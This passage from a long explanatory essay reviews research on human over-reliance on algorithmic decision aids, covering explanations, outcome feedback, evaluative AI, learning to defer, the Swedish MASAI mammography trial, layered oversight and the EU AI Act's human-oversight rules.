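In small mazes the highlighted path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted. They expected it to help in medium-sized mazes, but it didn't. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve but still let a person follow a highlighted line. According to an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy in those mazes, so this is one of the few remedies that seem to have improved both. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions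 ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow. People also relied on wrong suggestions less when they earned more for right answers.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward and is not just a fixed weakness of human thinking. But mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because anyone can see that a path that crosses a wall is wrong. Few explanations of real decisions show so conclusively whether the decision is right. Suppose a bail score comes with the explanation that the defendant has missed court twice before. The judge can check the court records, but however clearly the screen displays them, she can't determine from them whether he will miss his next hearing.

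Other decisions are more like mazes. An explanation of a Robodebt calculation could have shown that each fortnight's "earnings" were a yearly total divided by 26, next to what the person had reported. A caseworker who saw the same figure repeated 26 times for a casual worker could easily have spotted the problem, and so could the recipient if the first letter had included the explanation. In such cases, an explanation helps if it shows the step most likely to be wrong, which a general account of how the system works may not do.

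Two other experiments fit this account. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes one in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A source can be quicker to check than an argument, if it exists and someone opens it. In the other experiment, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the whole solution reduced it more. The designers had withheld part of the solution to make people think, but people may have found the whole solution easier to check.

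### Learning from outcomes

A person can also learn when to trust an algorithm by finding out which of its outputs were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have rarely given people this chance. They re-examined the experiments in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies.

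The re-analysis compares the studies with and without this feedback. The figures are again Hedges' g, measured against whichever performed better, the person or the AI.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss, while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain that could be due to chance. The difference between the two was 0.60, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.94, which favours feedback but leaves the size of its effect very uncertain. In studies without explanations, the researchers found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

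It makes sense that feedback and explanations would work better together. Someone who knows only that an AI got a case wrong learns to trust it a little less in general. If she also knows which features of the case the AI used, she can begin to learn where it goes wrong and override it only in those cases.

However, none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The ten that provided it may differ from the other 64 in ways that matter more. For example, they may have used tasks at which people were already better than the AI, where combining people and AI tends to work well anyway. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the feedback.

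Shaw and Nave's third experiment assigned feedback at random, but only together with payment for right answers. Its result was still better than that of forcing in the meal experiment, because over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance among the answers people consulted.

Feedback is also hard to provide where it would be most useful. For example, a judge who detains everyone with a high score will never see a high score turn out to be wrong, so the feedback she gets will mislead her. An agency could instead have its staff practise on old cases whose outcomes it has established by careful investigation. This takes money and time, and old cases won't include the mistakes that a new version of the algorithm makes.

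### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in 2023. Most decision aids give a recommendation and then justify it, leaving the person to accept or reject it. Under Miller's "evaluative AI", the person decides which possibilities to consider, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each one but needn't recommend any of them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could ask what in the patient's scan supports or counts against that diagnosis, then do the same for heart failure.

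One way to build such a tool uses a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight = log (chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false)

Evidence for the hypothesis has a positive weight and evidence against it a negative one. For example, a benefits officer might wonder whether a claimant is hiding earnings. An unexplained bank deposit is four times as likely if he is as if he isn't, which gives a weight of about +1.4 (using natural logarithms). A letter from his former employer is only a fifth as likely if he is, which gives about −1.6. If the two are independent, the officer can add the weights, and the total of −0.2 counts slightly against the suspicion. She must still allow for how common hidden earnings are.

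Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a tool of this kind in 2024 by having people estimate the price range of houses. People who got evidence for and against each range made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than people who got a recommendation. They also under-relied on it slightly more, since they had no recommendation to follow when it was right, but overall the gain outweighed the loss. The result is promising, but it comes from one fairly simple task and gives little indication of how well such a tool would work in a court or hospital.

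A related experiment, in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared an AI that recommended an action with one that only flagged a risk. People read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The race and religion of the man in crisis varied at random. When a biased AI recommended calling the police, people became more likely to do so for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. People may have ignored the flag altogether, though, in which case they would also miss an accurate warning.

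Evaluative AI leaves the person dependent on the machine in other ways. If the tool selects the evidence, its mistakes will affect which facts she sees and how important they seem. She may find a missing fact harder to notice than a wrong conclusion. She could also stop weighing the evidence and pick the option with the highest total, especially when she is busy. The display would then work as a recommendation again.

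### Values and warnings

A much lighter remedy is to tell people something about the AI before they use it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday. GPT-4o suggested continuations as they typed. Some people first saw a chart of the AI's "values", made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey.

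Across the three groups that saw a chart, the AI's share of the finished text was on average 20% lower than in the control group. Only one group differed significantly, with the share falling from 36.4% to 23.8%. This group's pieces were also less similar to one another.

This result is harder to interpret because the control group answered questions about their own values before writing, while the group whose reliance fell answered them afterwards. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the same chart, so it differed from the control group only in having seen the chart. Its reliance did not fall significantly. The chart may therefore have reduced reliance only because people hadn't just answered the questions, or answering them first may have affected how the control group wrote.

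The experiment also can't show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately, because a description of a favourite holiday has no right answer. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so using fewer of them mostly didn't mean avoiding bias. Using fewer suggestions may be a benefit in itself for someone who wants her writing to sound like her own. But a reviewer who indiscriminately cut her use of an algorithm by a third would also lose a third of its good advice.

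Welzel and Vincent showed writers live measures of how much their text resembled the AI's suggestions. The measures seemed to make writers more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tested them.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

To find out whether a remedy preserves skill, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again, partly because people can learn an AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made a consistent error. They made the same error when they later did the task alone.

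*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on preventing people from picking up an AI's bias. In most of the groups, people classified 60 images with a faulty AI and then 25 without it. A warning about the risk of error reduced how much of the bias they picked up. A simple warning can therefore have some effect after people stop using the AI, at least for the next few minutes.

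Whether people learn from an AI seems to depend on how much of the decision it leaves to them. Krzysztof Gajos, who worked on the meal experiment, and Lena Mamykina ran three experiments on nutritional decisions in 2022. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing they could use later. The same was true of people who answered before seeing the AI's advice, a standard forcing design. Only people who got an explanation without a recommendation both decided better and learned.

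This is some of the best support for Miller's approach, although it did not test his full proposal. Better decisions and retained skill need separate tests, because answering first improved decisions but did not help people retain skill.

An AI may be able to recommend an answer and still teach if its explanation addresses the person's mistake. In 2025 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person was likely to make. People who saw these explanations became better at deciding alone than people who saw ordinary ones, and they were no less accurate when they had the AI. These gains were in learning by people new to a task, though, while Bainbridge worried about experts losing a skill they already have. None of these experiments lasted long enough for that to happen.

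### Friction and use

Forcing works by making an algorithm less convenient, and convenience is usually why an organisation bought it. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files adds 20 minutes to a caseworker's day. Writing down her own answer first may take longer still, especially if she has to read the whole file to reach one. That full reading may be what the decision subject needs. But if the agency set her workload on the assumption that the algorithm would save time, adding the step without reducing that workload retrofits her again, because she will have to rush something else or find a way round the step.

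Reviewers can easily get round many forcing designs. If the advice appears only after they answer, they can enter anything to reveal it, and if they have to write a reason, they can paste in their previous one. There was little sign of this in the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, where people asked to examine one step of a plan usually examined several. But they were study participants who were paid by the hour and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

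Buçinca and colleagues suggest using strong forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the meal experiment, the harm from forcing, if any, was on questions the AI got right, so a system that applied it mainly to doubtful outputs could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. Staff might also tolerate an interruption on one file in ten more readily than on every file. But it is hard to know which outputs are doubtful. A wrong output given with high confidence would pass without an interruption, and a reviewer might take that as a sign that it was safe.

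People can also get used to an interruption and stop noticing it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline. None of the trials of AI interfaces discussed here lasted long enough to show whether this happens with them too. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the trial with AI-written plans took an hour. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues used their new interface for about three weeks, but the study had no comparison group. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people typically took part in a single session and made about 30 decisions, which is less than a day's work for a caseworker who handles 40 files a day.

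## Other ways to divide the work between people and machines

Most of the interfaces in those trials still required the reviewer to judge an algorithm's output on every case. If people are bad at that job, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, an organisation can change it. It can automate a different part of the work, send people fewer cases, use a prediction for something milder than a decision, check the algorithm's results in bulk, or remove the reviewer.

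### Automating some stages and not others

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. The gate and the switch that Baum and Laux describe are neighbouring steps on this scale.

Few real systems use the same level of automation throughout. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages and proposed that designers choose a level for each. The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County shows why choosing separately helps.

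| Stage | Who does it at the hotline |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software pulls the family's records, and the worker listens to the caller |
| Analysing it | Software calculates a risk score, and the worker forms her own view |
| Choosing an action | The worker decides, but needs a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores |
| Carrying it out | People visit the family |

The county automated much of the analysis, little of the decision and none of the action. Robodebt automated nearly all of the work but left one piece of information gathering, finding the fortnightly earnings, to the people who received the letters.

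Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to consider first how each choice would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how harmful a wrong action would be. They were more willing to automate gathering and analysing information than choosing an action, at least where mistakes are dangerous. Tim Miller's evaluative AI divides the work similarly, supplying evidence and leaving the conclusion to the person.

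The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the stages only refine the old scale and still imply that full automation is the goal. This seems unfair to the 2000 paper, which gives designers several reasons to stop short of that goal. But he is right about how people have used the scale. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously they took it, and the car industry's six levels of self-driving still form a single scale from no automation to full autonomy.

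The stages are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Software that chooses which records a worker sees influences her decision, even if she makes it alone. In Poland's job centres, clerks may have made many of their decisions while they were supposedly just entering information.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman proposes plotting automation and human control on two separate axes, rather than treating them as opposites, so that a system can be high or low on each.

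A surgical robot is high on both automation and human control. It automates fine movement, which lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to approve its release during a crash. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on control, because people want to do the playing themselves. A mousetrap is low on both.

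Shneiderman thinks complex and poorly understood tasks usually call for a lot of both human control and automation, but he warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. He says its designers believed it could not fail, but the NTSB found that Boeing had analysed a false activation and was counting on the pilots to correct it.

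His remedy for excessive human control is the interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the operator wants. For example, a pilot can't engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Offices could use more interlocks. Software that blocked debt notices based only on averaged income would have stopped much of Robodebt without relying on anyone's vigilance.

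The surgical robot is a favourable example, though, because high automation and high human control are much easier to combine when a machine carries out a person's decision than when it proposes one. The surgeon decides what to cut and the robot helps her do it, so there is no second decision to conflict with hers. A risk score answers a question the judge is also trying to answer. When the two answers differ, one has to prevail, so giving the judge more power reduces the score's influence.

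The framework also has no unit for measuring control. Polish clerks formally had a lot of control because they could change any profile, but hardly any of them used it.

Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* that human-centred AI has had little effect outside research. They drew on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents, most of which suited tasks where a machine would replace a person. AI patents had cited only 13.4% of publications from the main human-computer interaction venues, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. Patents are weak evidence about workplaces, since many never become products and good interface design may not need a patent.

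Constantinides and Quercia also describe an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overrode its confident predictions and relied on its uncertain ones, even where their own assessment was better. If people combine their judgment with a machine's predictions this badly, it may be better to give each case to either a person or a machine.

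### Sending only some cases to a person

Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, ideally whenever

chance that the person is right on this case > chance that the model is right on this case.

Simple systems for dividing cases between a machine and a person use only the model's confidence, and pass any case below a threshold to the person. Others add a second model that predicts the person's mistakes, and compare its predictions with the first model's confidence. "Coverage" is the developers' term for the share of cases that the machine keeps.

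Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 1,000 cases. Its model is right on 97% of the 700 clear ones and 70% of the 300 hard ones.

| | Clear cases right (of 700) | Hard cases right (of 300) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 679 | 210 | 88.9% |
| People decide the hard cases, with 80% accuracy | 679 | 240 | 91.9% |
| People decide the hard cases, with 65% accuracy | 679 | 195 | 87.4% |

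If staff are right on 80% of the hard cases, the agency makes 30 fewer mistakes, and they read 300 files instead of 1,000. But deferral helps only if they are right on more than 70%. A system that defers based only on its own confidence would send them the same 300 files whether they were right on 80% or 65%.

Every row includes the 21 mistakes on clear cases. The model's confidence is high in those cases, so the people affected will get a human decision only if they ask for one.

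The agency also has to know how well its staff do on hard cases, and results from a mixed caseload can be misleading. Suppose staff scored 80% on hard files when these were mixed in with easy ones. They may do worse once the system sends them only hard files. If their score drops to 65%, as in the last row of the table, the agency makes more mistakes than the model would have made alone.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that a change in the mix of cases can affect people's accuracy. They first showed that three common deferral methods tend to pass people a lopsided selection of cases. On a set of chest X-rays in which one class was rare, the methods deferred about 10% of all the images but between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. A model should be less sure about a class it has seen few examples of, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means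 the person sees a very different mix of cases from the full set.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some got an even mix, while others got mostly one kind. Those who got mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind, whichever it was.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a mix of answers and, when they didn't get one, changed right answers to wrong ones, like students in a multiple-choice exam who start to doubt themselves after answering "B" six times in a row. This is the opposite of what tends to happen in searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, where people miss the target. The explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and classifying galaxies is very different from judging benefit claims. If this explanation holds up, though, a simple remedy would be for the agency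 to tell its staff what mix of cases to expect.

Fatigue is another reason why accuracy may not stay at 80%. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system that counts the cases it has sent to the person. They assumed that her accuracy rises briefly as she warms up and then falls, for example from a peak of 100% to a floor of 70%. The system learns when to stop sending her cases, within limits on how much of the work she should do. It was more accurate than earlier methods, but the experts were simulated, with fatigue curves the researchers wrote themselves. The result shows that the method can exploit a known pattern of fatigue, but not whether real experts tire in that pattern.

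I would also worry about what such a system does to the people it decides about.

Two claimants with equally hard files could be treated differently, with a caseworker handling one at nine in the morning and the model handling the other at four in the afternoon because the caseworker is tired by then. Zhang and colleagues treat recovery within a session as negligible, but a manager who knows that staff are tired can give them a break or hire another person. Routing cases around an exhausted reviewer fits the work to her limits, which is better than ignoring them, but it leaves in place the workload that exhausted her.

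Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they handled cases the AI had deferred to them than when they handled a random selection. They also point out that deferral leaves people without help on the hardest cases. Showing them the model's uncertain guess may not solve this, because another experiment found that seeing the guess anchored people's judgments.

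### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field test of dividing work by risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need a second reader. This approach resembles learning to defer but is more cautious, because at least one radiologist still reads every image.

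*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

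The software also marked suspicious spots on the images but hid the marks at first. The radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading, much like the forcing designs in which people answer before they see the advice. But the overall risk score was visible from the start, because the researchers wanted it to make the radiologists more alert on high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones.

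Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in January 2026, reports the final results, on cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

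| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Few remedies for over-reliance have both saved work and improved results.

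The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they could. The trial therefore shows that dropping most second readings did not make screening much worse at preventing missed cancers, but not that it made screening better at this.

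Higher sensitivity isn't quite proof of benefit either. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all of these would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but judging by the rates, it had only about 11 fewer. The others might have caused trouble later, in which case finding them early could help a great deal, or they might never have caused any. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. But among the invasive cancers, the largest rise was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of these women benefited.

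The radiologists used their own judgement. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9%. If they had followed every flag, many more healthy women would have had a frightening letter and further tests.

Detection also seems to have improved as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim results for the first 80,000 women, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That gap of about 20% had grown to 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software, and perhaps came to trust it more because they found out what happened to the women they called back. This would fit the evidence that people use an algorithm better when they learn the outcomes, but the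 interim gap was uncertain enough that the rise could also be due to chance.

The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the division of work, the visible scores or the marks. It used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine in one part of Sweden, with 16 radiologists, nearly all of whom had more than five years' experience of screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose in two larger programmes elsewhere, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women and from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark, but neither programme assigned women to AI at random.

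Breast screening programmes, unlike most offices, can also check their decisions against later evidence. A biopsy shows whether the radiologist was right to call a woman back, and a cancer registry eventually reveals many of the cancers the radiologist missed. There is no comparable registry of benefit claims that an agency wrongly stopped.

### A prompt instead of a penalty

An agency that can't tell which of its flags are wrong can still reduce the harm a wrong flag does. New Mexico took this approach in a case Guszcza describes, responding to a fraud algorithm's flags with pop-up messages about honest reporting instead of cutting people off.

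Most of the people with the highest scores could still be innocent, even when the algorithm predicts well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are misreporting their earnings, and the algorithm flags 200 people who are 20 times as likely as the average claimant to be doing so. Since the average is 1%, 20% of those flagged, or 40 people, are misreporting, and the other 160 have done nothing wrong.

If the agency stops payments to everyone flagged, it ends 40 improper claims but also stops payments to 160 people who are entitled to them. If it instead shows all claimants a message that halves misreporting, it ends about 50 improper claims, and nobody loses a payment they are owed. The message works without the algorithm, so before building an algorithm, an agency should test whether its predictions would add anything.

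Guszcza proposes to "push the worst, nudge the rest". The agency assigns its investigators to the cases with the highest scores and sends everyone else a prompt. In his example, New York City used an algorithm to rank building sites by risk. About 10% of inspections ended in an order to vacate before the ranking, and about 70% did afterwards. A high score led to an inspection, and the order to vacate depended on what the inspector found. Owners of less risky buildings could get a letter encouraging them to fix problems themselves.

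Robodebt's first letter differed from New Mexico's prompts because anyone who ignored it could end up with a debt. A New Mexico prompt does not change the payment if the person does nothing, so a letter sent to an old address does no harm.

The evidence for New Mexico's success is thin. Guszcza was writing in the magazine of Deloitte, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, and he gives the headline figure without saying how many people saw the message or how long the effect lasted. A message that claimants see every week could become less effective, as repeated security warnings do. The message also has to be true, and it would be a lie to tell people that 99 out of 100 of their neighbours report accurately in a county where only 90 do.

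### Checking patterns as well as cases

All these arrangements still need someone to notice when the algorithm goes wrong, and some faults are almost impossible to see one case at a time. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but if the software were worse at detecting this type, no radiologist could tell from a single image.

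Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers partly for this reason. Their framework came out of a seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and Miller is one of its lead authors. They describe at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and changes the system, the task or the organisation.
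- Compliance oversight makes sure that the system meets legal and contractual duties.

Their main example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees a false alarm overrides it for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks at results over weeks and may notice that false alarms are becoming more common. A governance committee can then restrict the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, but they use different information and have different powers. One person can work in more than one layer. For example, the radiologist can also report a pattern of false alarms.

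Some faults are much easier to see in bulk. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 3% of claimants in general but 9% of seasonal workers. A caseworker who reads 40 files a day, four of them from seasonal workers, will meet about seven wrong flags on seasonal workers in a month of 20 working days, compared with two or three if the model treated them like everyone else. Even if she recognised every error, she might put the difference down to bad luck. An auditor who pools the files of 25 such caseworkers has 2,000 from seasonal workers, with about 180 errors where she would expect 60. She will see the difference, provided that somebody has found out which flags were wrong.

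The layers depend on each other. If reviewers approve everything without looking, their records won't contain the corrections a safety officer needs to spot a pattern. And if nobody acts on the pattern, reviewers keep correcting the same error. This is roughly what happened with Robodebt, where a tribunal rejected income averaging in case after case while the government continued to use it. The tutors who supervised the learning assistant had a similar complaint on a much smaller scale.

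Gaube and colleagues set conditions for each part of an overseer's work. Overseers must have access to the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and intervening must be feasible at the time. The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to leave the work to the other.

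Filling in a template doesn't test the framework, and nobody has yet shown that organisations with these layers make fewer mistakes. The framework could also lead three groups of people to each assume that another group is checking. Systemic oversight can find a pattern only after it has affected people, so an irreversible decision still needs some protection beforehand.

### Taking the reviewer out

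Sometimes the best division of work leaves no reviewer at all. Meehl's evidence on statistical prediction points this way, and so does the finding that people with an AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. When each case has two possible answers, a reviewer improves accuracy only if

error rate × share of errors she catches > (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs she overturns.

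Suppose she catches half of an algorithm's errors. If the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, she can overturn up to one in eight of its right outputs and still break even. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she can overturn only about one in 98. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore become harmful after an upgrade without getting any worse at her job. (This counts all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly stopping a benefit is much worse than wrongly paying one, she may be worth keeping because she prevents the worse kind.)

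Breast screening may be approaching this point. In another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, radiologists and AI read the same mammograms independently. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, according to *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent the examination to a consensus conference, where radiologists still discussed the case. The study therefore supports using AI in place of a radiologist for the initial reading, but it does not show what would happen if software also decided whom to call back.

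Removing a reviewer is easiest to defend when a mistake does little harm, as in New Zealand's plan to automate approvals but not refusals, or when nobody could act in time, as with an airbag. Shneiderman adds that systems with no time for human control need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, because the consequences of failure are so serious.

Even a poor reviewer may have been doing several useful things, and an organisation that removes her has to provide for each of them:

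- **Finding errors.** Staff can investigate a random sample of decisions thoroughly, including those that nobody complained about.
- **Hearing facts the system doesn't have.** The person affected needs an easy way to supply them before the decision takes effect.
- **Noticing change.** Someone has to watch for a rise in errors or a shift in the kinds of cases coming in, and have the power to switch the system off.
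- **Answering for the outcome.** A named official should be responsible for the system's results, and someone with authority to reverse a decision should hear challenges to it.

The sample needs to be large enough to show a change in the error rate. If an algorithm's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a check of 100 cases will find about four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. A check of 1,000 will find about 40 instead of 20, which is hard to dismiss as chance. For an agency that decides 50,000 cases a year, 1,000 is only 2% of the total, so reviewers can spend more time on each case than a caseworker with 40 files a day can.

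This works only if the investigators can find out the right answer. They can establish what a claimant earned if they have enough time and the right payslips, but they can't check a decision to keep a defendant in jail in the same way. An agency that automates such decisions could learn how often the system is wrong only by releasing some of the people the system had marked for detention, and few officials would want to defend that.

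Under Robodebt, the agency removed the staff and put nothing in their place. Only the people accused of owing money were left to find the system's errors, and they had less time, fewer records and more to lose than the agency did.

Full automation also erodes the expertise needed to check it. The people who can investigate a sample well are mostly people who once decided such cases every day. Ten years after its last caseworker leaves, an agency may still have the budget for an audit but nobody who can recognise a wrong decision. To prevent this, an agency could keep a small group deciding real cases from start to finish without the algorithm, and compare the algorithm's decisions with theirs. This would cost money every year, and the benefit would be hard to see until something went wrong.

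## Rules on human review and the right to contest a decision

The law often requires a person to take part in algorithmic decisions, so an agency may have to keep its human reviewers even if it finds that they make decisions worse. Lawmakers usually expect reviewers to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The rules give reviewers the power to overrule the algorithm but mostly leave their workload, information and incentives to their employers, and these strongly affect whether reviewers use that power.

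### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or agencies use to assess benefit claims. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee it must be able, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

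- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

It is easy to give reviewers the power to override a decision, but Polish job centre clerks had that power and changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since the trained doctors in the Pakistan trial still did much worse when the chatbot's recommendations contained errors.

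In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided it came with a written warning about its limits. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested warnings of this kind in an experiment and found limited effects.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it mentions only automation bias, when reviewers can also be biased against algorithms. They worry that providers will think a notice is enough to meet the duty, and argue that courts and regulators should read it as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

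That reading also carries a risk, because a provider could protect itself by displaying doubts about every output, which would encourage reviewers to override more. The provider would have done its duty, but the organisation using the system and the people it decides about would bear the consequences when reviewers rejected correct outputs.

The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This partly answers a criticism Crootof and her co-authors made of the 2021 draft, under which users only had to follow the provider's instructions on oversight and nobody was responsible for the person and the machine together.

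Laux and Ruschemeier still see a mismatch in the final law. The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, tiredness and accountability, which the deployer controls. A software company can't prevent an office from giving each caseworker 40 files a day. The office could point out that it had appointed a trained person with authority and that the Act sets no limit on her caseload. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether "support" includes enough time to read each file.

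Enforcement will also be difficult. When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, an inspector can't tell from that case alone whether the reviewer was biased or the case was hard. The inspector needs many decisions and the right answer to each. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then improve without a new law, but researchers don't yet agree even on how to measure reliance on AI. An inspector could more easily check whether a deployer had tested its reviewers on cases with known errors and kept the results.

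Article 14 also includes a firmer rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, they would both confirm only 9%. But they are looking at the same two photographs, so if one wrongly confirms a match, the other is more likely to do the same, and the real figure would be higher. EU or national law can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

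These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the best evidence on whether Article 14 can work comes from studies of reviewers in other settings.

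### When a score is already the decision

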